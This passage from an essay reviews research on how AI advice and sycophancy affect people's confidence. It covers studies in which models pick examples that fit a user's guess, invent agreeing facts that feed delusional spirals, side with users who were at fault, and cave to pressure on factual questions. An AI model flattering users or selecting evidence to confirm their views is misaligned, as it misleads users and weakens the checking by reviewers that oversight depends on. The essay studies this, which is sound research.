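Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs should give advice less weight than individuals do, because a pair already combines two opinions. An advisor's opinion therefore deserves one third of the weight when a pair consults the advisor, compared with half when an individual does. The pairs had given advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it, which matches this reasoning. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the partners had talked before committing to an estimate, so their opinions were not independent.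 The pairs' initial error averaged 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 when the estimates of two people who had worked separately were averaged. On that evidence, a pair's estimate deserved about as much weight as one person's.

The critics then repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019), with 303 pairs and 194 individuals across three studies. Pairs were again more confident than individuals and gave advice less weight. In the first study, pairs gave it a weight of 23% and individuals 36%. The other two studies added pairs whose members wrote down separate estimates before talking. These pairs were no more confident than pairs who talked straight away, and they gave advice about the same weight.

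They were more accurate, however. On Minson and Mueller's original questions, the average error across all three studies was 16.2 percentage points for individuals, 15.3 for pairs who talked straight away and 14.2 for pairs who wrote first. Pairs therefore lost about half the benefit of having a second person by talking too early, and their confidence did not reflect the loss. The size of the loss is uncertain, because in the second study the pairs who talked straight away did just as well on those questions as the pairs who wrote first.

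Schultze and colleagues found that a simple rule predicts how pairs treat advice. If an individual gives an advisor weight w, then

weight given by a group of N people = 2w / (N + 1)

Under this rule, an individual weight of 30% becomes 20% for a pair, which is close to the weight observed in the study. It would become 12% for a group of four, but the study tested only pairs. The rule is appropriate when group members have judged independently, and pairs seem to follow it whether or not they have. Pairs who talked first knew they had done so, but they probably didn't know that this made their second opinion less valuable. Their mistake is therefore more excusable than trusting opinions that someone has openly selected for agreement.

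The replications give less support to Minson and Mueller's explanation that pairs resist advice because they are more confident. Confidence did not significantly account for the difference between pairs and individuals in two of the three studies, and it accounted for about 10% of the difference in the combined data.

### Why popular answers feel right

People can be too sure of a widely shared answer without knowing that anyone shares it. Koriat found that when people judged misleading lines and shapes, their confidence followed the popularity of an answer rather than its correctness. The same pattern holds for word matching and memory for sentences. In most fields the popular answer is usually right, so confidence is normally a good guide to accuracy.

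Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2015) explain this with a model in which people answer a question by recalling a few clues and choosing the option that most of those clues support. The more consistently the clues support one option, the more confident people feel. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of clues, so the option that most of the pool supports becomes the popular answer.

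Suppose that 80% of the clues people associate with Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person thinks of three clues at random. About 90% of people will choose Sydney, and 57% of those will have three clues that all point to it. Only 8% of those who choose Canberra will have three clues that agree. People who are wrong will therefore feel surer, on average, than people who are right. Koriat's own simulation, in which people draw up to seven clues and stop once three in a row agree, gives the same pattern. The model also fits the finding that people who answer the same question on several occasions are more confident when they give their usual answer.

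Nobody in these experiments had seen whether others agreed with them, so the results do not show that people reason badly about agreement. They do complicate other evidence. If a survey finds that people with majority opinions are more confident, that doesn't show that the majority's support made them more confident. Koriat and his co-authors accept that learning of others' agreement can also raise confidence. In an experiment they cite, people who learned that most others shared their attitude were more certain of it than people who learned that most others disagreed.

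If the model is right, two people who agree may be counting the same clues twice. Each may have chosen Sydney, and felt confident in that choice, because it is larger and more famous. Hearing the other say "Sydney" then makes both more confident, although neither has learned anything new about Australia.

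## The case that sycophantic models create false certainty

In the calorie experiment, researchers picked opinions that matched each participant's guess. A sycophantic model can do that for every user, and it can select evidence as well as opinions. Suppose the billing reviewer writes "this looks fine to me", and the model replies with three sample invoices that the new code handles correctly but leaves out refunds, which the code gets wrong. If the reviewer checks the three invoices, they will all be correct, and the check won't reveal the refund error.

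Several researchers think this makes sycophantic models more dangerous than advisors who simply agree. People tend to give too little weight to other people's opinions, and a bare "yes" is just another opinion, but selected examples look like facts about the world, which a reasonable person should take seriously. If these researchers are right, even unbiased people can become nearly certain of a mistake without being told anything false.

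### How selected evidence misleads a rational person

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, put the argument in mathematical form. Their user is a perfect Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user starts with a degree of belief p(h) in each possible explanation h and tells a chatbot one of them, h*. The chatbot replies with a new piece of data, d, and the user applies Bayes' rule:

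belief in h after seeing d = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is how likely d would be if h were true. The denominator, p(d), is how likely the user thought d was overall, which is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the explanations.

An impartial chatbot ignores h* and draws its data from the world. As the replies accumulate, the true explanation predicts them better than its rivals do, and the user's belief in it approaches certainty. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its data from the world as it would be if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates their beliefs by the same rule.

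Batista and Griffiths assume that users name explanations in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who thinks an explanation is 70% likely names it 70% of the time. The chance that the chatbot shows d is then the sum of p(d | h*) × p(h*) over everything the user might name, which equals p(d). Averaging over all possible replies cancels the two and leaves the average belief in h at p(h), where it started.

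Suppose 100 engineers are looking for the cause of faulty invoices. Each thinks a rounding error is 70% likely and a time-zone error 30% likely. Fractions of a cent appear in 80% of the faulty invoices if rounding is the cause, but in only 20% if time zones are. Seventy engineers tell a sycophantic model that they suspect rounding, and 30 that they suspect time zones. The model shows each engineer one invoice, drawn as if that engineer's theory were true. On average, 62 see fractions of a cent and become 90% sure of rounding, while the other 38 drop to 37% sure. The group's average belief in rounding is still 70%, whichever cause is real. With an impartial model, the average would have dropped to 48% after one invoice each if time zones were to blame.

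More invoices split the engineers further. About 70 become almost certain of rounding and about 30 almost certain of time zones, again regardless of the truth. Each engineer assumes that the model picked the invoices without regard to the engineer's theory, and weighs them correctly under that assumption. Engineers who knew how the model chose would have stayed at 70%.

The balance in the group's average depends on the assumption about what people tell the chatbot. Real people may instead name the explanation they think is most likely. All 100 engineers would then name rounding and become almost certain of it.

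### A guessing game with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. People try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and they mostly test examples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increasing even numbers". Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so those examples fit it too, and people had no reason to drop their wrong guess.

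In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the examples. In each of three rounds, 557 people recruited online saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and the later examples depended on the chatbot's instructions. For a participant who guessed "goes up by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

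| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default model, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which examples to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate for the default model, so flattery doesn't seem to be what held people back.

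Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The group that saw random examples lost 56.8 points, so it must have started at an average of at least 56.8. The default group had seen the same numbers when it rated its first guesses, so it probably started at a similar level. If so, it finished above 60% confidence with about 6% of its guesses right. Much of that overconfidence was probably there before the chatbot supplied any examples of its own. The default model seems mainly to have preserved overconfidence that random examples would have removed.

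The 5.4-point rise was statistically significant, but the experiment had no control group working without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the rise, if any, was calibration loss.

The difference between the default and random groups is the strongest result, and it holds despite the experiment's uneven dropout. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming examples. Even if everyone missing from the random group had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would have been about 25%.

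Other comparisons are weaker. Participants who saw disconfirming examples did not find the rule significantly more often than those who saw confirming ones (p = .14), as the theory predicts they should. This is possibly because a sequence like 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but not "goes up by equal steps", whereas random even numbers rule out many wrong guesses at once. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. But for discovery rates, their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 points, more than the 8.2 points separating the default chatbot from the disconfirming one.

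The game was also abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. A model that offers examples fitting the user's guess may be responding as if the user had asked for help with that guess. Batista and Griffiths list this as one of several possible explanations. The effect on the user would be the same, but a developer would have to fix it differently.

### More certain about politics and personal conflicts

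Most experiments on sycophancy and confidence concern political opinions or personal conflicts, which usually have no agreed right answer. These experiments can therefore show that people became more certain, but not that they became too certain.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave the ratings again. One version of the chatbot validated the participant's view, another questioned it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and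 covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Rathje and colleagues report that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic ones, which suggests that people who can choose a model will pick the one that makes them more certain.

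The third experiment, with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave participants facts that supported or opposed their view, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any facts. The effect on certainty and extremity came mainly from the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' theory that selected data creates false certainty, and it means that a model could stop flattering people and still make them too sure of their views.

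Someone who hears three true facts in favor of gun control has learned something, and may be justified in becoming modestly more certain if they know the facts were selected. But after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. That effect is harder to justify, because a chat about politics gave them little evidence of either trait.

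In personal conflicts, users usually want confirmation that they behaved well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call giving that confirmation social sycophancy and point out that a model can do it while contradicting the user. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user by disagreeing with them.

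Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more than human advisors did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, the endorsement rate was 47%. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. For a typical model, most replies to the advice requests and the harmful statements were of this kind.

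Cheng and colleagues accept in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a critical letter from Meng in *Science*, that any single human baseline for comparison is imperfect. Their reason is that people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as a poster whom members of the Reddit forum had blamed for a conflict. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behavior, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right. Ratings were 2.0 points higher after the endorsing reply in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.0 point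 higher than the others did and were less willing to apologize or make amends.

The obvious remedies did not reduce the effect. A neutral, machine-like tone influenced people's judgments about as much as a warm one. Participants who believed an AI wrote the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person did, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who saw the advisor as objective.

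All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people less sure rather than sycophantic replies making them surer. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as mild support. But affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides.

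The imagined conflicts come closest to having a right answer, since the forum's members agreed that the poster was at fault. Participants who read the endorsing reply moved away from that verdict. In the live conversations, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was right, and some participants may well have been right.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested explicit warnings, which might work better than a label that only identifies the AI. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither significantly reduced people's belief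 that they were in the right. The result for belief is inconclusive by the standard that Ibrahim and colleagues set in advance. The data are compatible with no benefit and also with a small one, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't retest whether sycophancy itself raises conviction.

### Delusional spiraling

Some people have become certain of very strange things after long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 such cases collected by the Human Line Project. Case reports cannot establish that sycophancy was the cause, so Chandra and colleagues built a model to test whether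 it could be.

A simulated user wants to know whether a statement is true, such as "vaccines are safe", and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen with a probability that matches their current belief. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports on one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The chatbot gives sycophantic replies with probability π and impartial ones otherwise.

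The user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5. One invented fact against vaccines moves the user from 50% to 60% confidence that they are unsafe. The user is then more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, and the chatbot is more likely to support it again. After twelve more replies against vaccines than for them, the user's confidence in the false belief passes 99%, the threshold for what Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

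They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π they tested. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became certain of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, but only because they happened to voice that opinion early on. This is the engineers' situation with a group that starts evenly divided. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer than one that invented facts to agree with them.

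Making the chatbot truthful reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which of its two facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, at least one of the facts supports it 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact 40% of the time.

Warning users also helped, but it didn't solve the problem either. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but had to infer from the conversation how often it was sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the sycophancy was so obvious that users discounted what the chatbot said. Informed users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that made things up, probably because bias is harder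 to detect when a chatbot only selects which truths to share. Torres also came to suspect his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty in a careful reasoner, but not how often this happens. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real person can ask a doctor. The right value of π is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest roughly 50 to 70% for leading models, based on measurements by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite the same work for a figure of 58%, but add that in only 15% of cases did models switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a user disagreed.

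### Newer models and contrary evidence

Sycophancy was still common in a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested it with no special instructions, with instructions to be objective, and with instructions to be sycophantic. On three sets of two-option opinion questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer to a factual question, its final answer was right 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the objective version. The two versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way rather than its underlying knowledge.

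One of their tests resembles the billing review. The model commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, both with and without a remark from the user such as "I really like" the piece. When the two sets of comments differed in tone, the default model was more positive after the remark 95% of the time. Instructing the model to be objective reduced this to 65%. The reviewer who writes "this looks fine to me" will probably get a more positive review, even from a fairly new model.

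Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the model. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average rise did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version, 4% with the default and 10% with the most sycophantic, so drops did not become consistently rarer as sycophancy increased. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in the average. The general rise may have come from the conversation itself, since Heath and Gonzalez found that people who explain their choices grow surer of them.

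For tasks with right answers, Naveed and Fain cite Bo and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions about a technical problem. This supports the number game result in a more realistic setting.

The most direct counterevidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 settings. On average, the advice moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, in both moral and non-moral decisions, even though the model flattered them and gave more reasons for their side than against it. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted that the advice would reinforce those leanings.

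A sycophantic model can still improve decisions if it includes some opposing reasons. People have usually thought of the main arguments for what they already want to do, so when a model lists four reasons for it and two against, they may learn more from the two against. The chatbots that confirmed a guess in the number game gave no opposing reasons, since each reply was a single example that fit. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's result is about what people chose, and people can end up too sure of a decision whether or not they changed it.

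## Whether ordinary AI advice inflates confidence when it agrees

If the billing reviewer pastes in the code without comment, the model can't flatter the reviewer by echoing a stated opinion. A reply that the change is sound is then agreement without flattery. The reviewer will probably still become more confident, and the increase may or may not be larger than the model's reliability warrants.

The main experiments on AI advice show that agreement from an ordinary AI makes people more confident, but they do not show how much of the increase is unwarranted. An experiment that settled this would record people's answers and confidence before the advice, generate the advice without reference to those answers, and report the cases of agreement separately. It would also measure confidence in percentages and include a group that reconsidered their answers without advice. Each of the existing experiments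 does only part of this.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment that offers the most direct comparison. Participants became more certain after advice that matched their initial judgment than after advice that didn't. Once they accepted advice, they used it in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from their peers. The comparison isolates the effect of agreement, but it isn't evidence of inflated confidence, because confidence should also rise more after agreement under the formula for independent judges.

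### Panels of one, three and five advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested advisors that could not flatter participants. They gave 50 short profiles to each of 348 people recruited on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, rated their confidence from 0 to 6, read the advice, then answered and rated their confidence again. Their first answers were right 64% of the time.

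The advisors were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each was right on 35 of the 50 profiles, and GPT-4o turned the reasons for its predictions into short explanations. Participants saw one, three or five advisors. Some saw three advisors with human faces and names, which made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on the advice.

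Average confidence before and after the advice depended heavily on whether the panel was unanimous:

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advisors, unanimous | 3.90 → 4.41 | 3.66 → 4.06 | 3.86 → 4.26 |
| Three advisors, one dissenting | 3.47 → 3.26 | 3.69 → 3.46 | 3.58 → 3.36 |
| Five advisors, unanimous | 4.16 → 4.59 | 3.57 → 3.91 | 3.81 → 4.30 |
| Five advisors, one dissenting | 3.65 → 3.87 | 3.61 → 3.62 | 3.50 → 3.65 |
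| Five advisors, two dissenting | 3.79 → 3.17 | 3.54 → 3.13 | 3.35 → 3.21 |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that even a single dissenting opinion can make people more cautious. One dissenter lowered confidence in every task in panels of three, but only prevented a significant rise in panels of five. This difference is reasonable, since a four-to-one majority is better evidence than a two-to-one majority.

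The figures for unanimous panels combine cases where the panel agreed with the participant's initial answer and cases where it contradicted that answer. The main analysis doesn't separate the two, but other results allow a rough estimate of how common each was. In the income task with three advisors, participants' final answers matched a unanimous panel 97% of the time, and participants who had started with a different answer switched to the panel's 84% of the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the panel supported, the panel must have agreed with the participant's initial answer in about 81% of cases. The same calculation gives about 80% for the other two tasks. The rise in confidence after unanimous advice therefore comes mostly, though not entirely, from cases of agreement.

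Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by analyzing the two kinds of change separately. In an experiment with 304 people, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) analyzed "belief switches", in which someone changes sides, separately from "belief shifts", in which their conviction changes.

The more often the trees made the same mistakes as the participants, the less confidence their agreement justified. If their errors had been independent, a participant who was right 64% of the time should have become 81% confident after a single advisor agreed. But participants and single advisors seem to have agreed on about 70% of the profiles, rather than the 56% that independent errors would produce, so agreement justified only about 74% confidence.

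The advisors also made some of the same errors. Three independent advisors, each 70% accurate, would be unanimous in 37% of cases. These trees had all learned from the same 500 examples, and they were unanimous in more than half. Participants read three differently worded explanations and had little way of knowing how similar the programs behind them were.

It is hard to tell from a seven-point scale whether participants became too confident. In the dating task, average confidence rose by 0.31 points with one advisor, 0.13 with three and 0.21 with five. The median participant was right 64% of the time with one advisor and 68% with three, while five advisors were not significantly better than one. The one-advisor group therefore gained the most confidence but was less accurate than the three-advisor group, which gained the least. This is only a hint of overconfidence, because each group had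 only about 30 people and the groups started at different levels of confidence.

In the income task, three advisors also produced better results than one (73.7% against 70.6%), and five again gave no significant improvement over one. In the reoffending task, panel size made no significant difference. Everyone received advice, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from answering a second time. That can't be the whole explanation, because confidence fell when panels were closely divided.

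### When the AI displays its own confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence level to their predictions, and people's own confidence tends to move towards it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 predictions. They worked alone in the first round, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. Their confidence moved towards the AI's during the second round and remained closer to it in the third. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakened the effect.

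Participants' confidence was closer to the AI's when their final decision matched the AI's. This doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because some participants may have matched the AI only after changing their minds.

Moving towards the AI's confidence can make people underconfident as well as overconfident, because it is different from combining two pieces of evidence. Suppose someone is 70% sure of an answer, and an independent, well-calibrated AI gives the same answer with 90% confidence. By the formula for independent judges, the person should become about 95% sure, which is higher than either was alone. If the AI is only 60% sure, its agreement should still raise the person's confidence to about 78%. A person who just moves towards the AI's number will end up with too little confidence in both cases.

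The effect in the third round is harder to defend. An AI's confidence in its own predictions is no evidence of how well a person predicts without it. Participants may have learned something from working with the AI, but Li and colleagues warn that confidence can change in this way without any change in ability. The change could improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on their initial confidence. An overconfident person, for example, might benefit from working with a cautious AI.

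### Answers and explanations

An AI's explanation can raise confidence even when its answer doesn't. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel from eight options. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced a different model. Students saw on screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

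| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students' accuracy improved with the AI's answer but not with its explanation, and only the explanation raised their confidence. These averages seem to describe students whom the AI had just contradicted, so the unchanged confidence after its answer probably does not show that agreeing advice is harmless. Each block of eight puzzles ended early once the AI had contradicted the student four times. The appendix analyzes 206 trials in which the two had disagreed, and accuracy on what appear to be the same 206 trials is almost identical to the overall figures.

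The rise after the explanation was small, and explanations can help people answer correctly. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw ChatGPT-5's answers with its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. If the explanations had also made these students more confident, much of that increase would have been justified.

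On open-ended work, AI advice doesn't reliably make people more confident in themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people wrote plans. A quarter of the plans submitted after AI advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of plans written without it. Yet when the researchers controlled who received advice, the advice made no difference to self-confidence after the task. In the first study, self-confidence rose more among participants who declined the advice than among those who took it.

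Participants who relied more on the advice gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI. But they rated their confidence for the task as a whole and gave no initial answer for the AI to agree with, so these experiments can't show how agreement affects confidence.

### Errors confirmed and errors adopted

A critic could object that agreement is less dangerous than contradiction, because an AI that contradicts a right answer can persuade the person to make a new error, whereas one that agrees with a wrong answer confirms an error the person had already made. Much of the research on human-AI decisions treats overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, as the main problem.

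Suppose the billing reviewer judges 100 changes and is right on 70, while an independent model is right on 80. They are both wrong on 6 changes, and on another 14 the reviewer is right and the model wrong. If the reviewer gives in on half of those 14, the model introduces 7 errors and confirms 6. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, a person of accuracy a adopts more errors than the AI confirms when

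share of right answers given up after wrong advice > (1 − a) / a

The threshold does not depend on the AI's accuracy, which cancels out. It is 43% for a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, but only 11% for one who is right 90% of the time. Skilled reviewers make few errors for an AI to confirm and have many right answers that they could lose, so the critic's objection is strongest for them.

Shared errors shift the balance the other way, because a model that is wrong about the same changes as the reviewer confirms more of the reviewer's errors and contradicts fewer of their right answers. But confirmed errors are rarer when a question has many possible answers, because two judges who are both wrong often give different answers.

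Tsuchiya and Baba's results allow an estimate of both kinds of error. After wrong advice from a single advisor, participants gave up a right answer 51% of the time in the income task, 27% in the reoffending task and 44% in the dating task. Combined with the estimated overlap between participants and advisors, these rates imply that for every 100 profiles, the advisor confirmed about 17 or 18 of participants' errors, led them to adopt 3 to 6 new ones and corrected 6 to 11. These figures are approximate, partly because they use participants' average initial accuracy across all three tasks. Still, confirmed errors seem to have outnumbered adopted ones by about three to one or more, mainly because people and programs misjudged the same profiles.

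Overreliance was worse when a panel of three was unanimous and wrong. Participants who had initially been right switched to the wrong answer 79% of the time in the income task, 58% in the reoffending task and 68% in the dating task. In the last two tasks, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched to its answer at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Each participant saw few such cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but people apparently couldn't tell good unanimous advice from bad.

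In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also found overreliance. Their questions ranged from reading comprehension and graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behavior by AI assistants. They picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

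The 61% overstates the damage, because many of those people would have been wrong without help. Seeing the model's suggestions did not measurably reduce people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong. People who saw the suggestions were right on 24.6% of those questions, compared with 19.3% for people who worked alone, and the difference was not significant. On questions the model got right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%.

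The suggestions did real harm on 15 questions, which most people working alone answered correctly but most people shown two wrong suggestions did not. Some of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used the wrong suggestions as a shortcut. On 24 other questions, a correct suggestion led most people to the right answer, which most people working alone had missed. Xu and colleagues showed the suggestions before anyone had answered, so they could not separate errors that the model confirmed from errors it introduced. They also chose questions on which the model was uncertain, and people may respond differently to its advice on easier ones.

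The study's full set of questions gives an upper limit on how many errors people could adopt from the model. On only 8.9% of questions, the majority of participants working alone was right and the model was wrong, so a majority that always deferred to the model would have lost about 9 right answers per 100 questions. Both were wrong on about 22 in 100, but they may often have given different wrong answers, so not all of those would count as confirmed errors.

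In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students readily gave up right answers. Assuming the experiment's averages come from the 206 disagreements, students began with about 76 right answers, then lost about 43 of them and gained about 70 others after seeing the AI's answers. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Time may also matter. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people rejected more wrong AI predictions when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10.

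### When people reject the AI's answer

Other experiments find that people resist AI advice too much. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts, such as descriptions of car accidents, were truthful. Participants saw verdicts from a fictitious lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They followed the more accurate version more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the less they followed it, especially when it called an account a lie. Their judgments were no more accurate than the detector's, and in some cases less accurate.

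Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their own ability to detect lies. They also suggest that people assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them of lying. Some of the pattern may come from the scale, since people can move further from a verdict near one end than from one near the middle. The result seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, whose participants moved towards the AI's confidence, but the tasks differ. Guessing a stranger's income involves no accusation, and few people think they have a special talent for it.

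People may also reject an AI's answer because it contradicts what they expected. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on this. When events matched people's expectations, they tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted those expectations, often assuming the system was malfunctioning. Xu and colleagues similarly found 20 questions on which most people failed to choose a correct answer shown on their screen. On long reading passages, people seemed to have made up their minds before considering the suggestion.

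These findings are compatible with widespread overreliance. People seem to defer to AI advice when they are unsure or have no view of their own, and to resist it when they have a firm opinion. A reviewer with a firm opinion will adopt few of a model's errors but will also accept few of its corrections.

Dismissing disagreement can also make people overconfident, even without flattery from the model. By the arithmetic for independent judges, this happens when someone's confidence rises correctly after agreement but doesn't fall after disagreement. If the billing reviewer is right 70% of the time, uses an independent model that is right 80% of the time and treats every disagreement as a glitch, the reviewer's average confidence will exceed their accuracy by about 13 points.

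How often this happens depends on how people's confidence changes after an AI contradicts them, which few of these experiments report. In the puzzle experiment, confidence barely changed after advice that probably contradicted the students, but by then many had switched to the AI's answer, and their new answers were more accurate than their old ones. *What's the Difference?* predicts that contradicting advice will raise confidence, but by less than confirming advice does. If so, people who keep their own answers could become steadily more overconfident even with an AI that agrees and disagrees entirely on the merits.

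## Whether confident reviewers check less, and what oversight loses

At 70% confidence, the billing reviewer would probably have approved the change without asking the model. Someone could therefore object that the model's agreement did no harm because it didn't change the decision, and that the real danger is when an AI talks people out of right answers.

The objection doesn't hold, because reviewers can do more than approve or reject. They can also run another test, look up the refund rules, pass the change to a colleague or decline to sign. If a customer later complains about an invoice, reviewers have to decide whether to take the complaint seriously. All of these choices depend partly on how sure the reviewer is, so unwarranted confidence can let a fault through without changing anyone's first verdict.

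### What confidence controls

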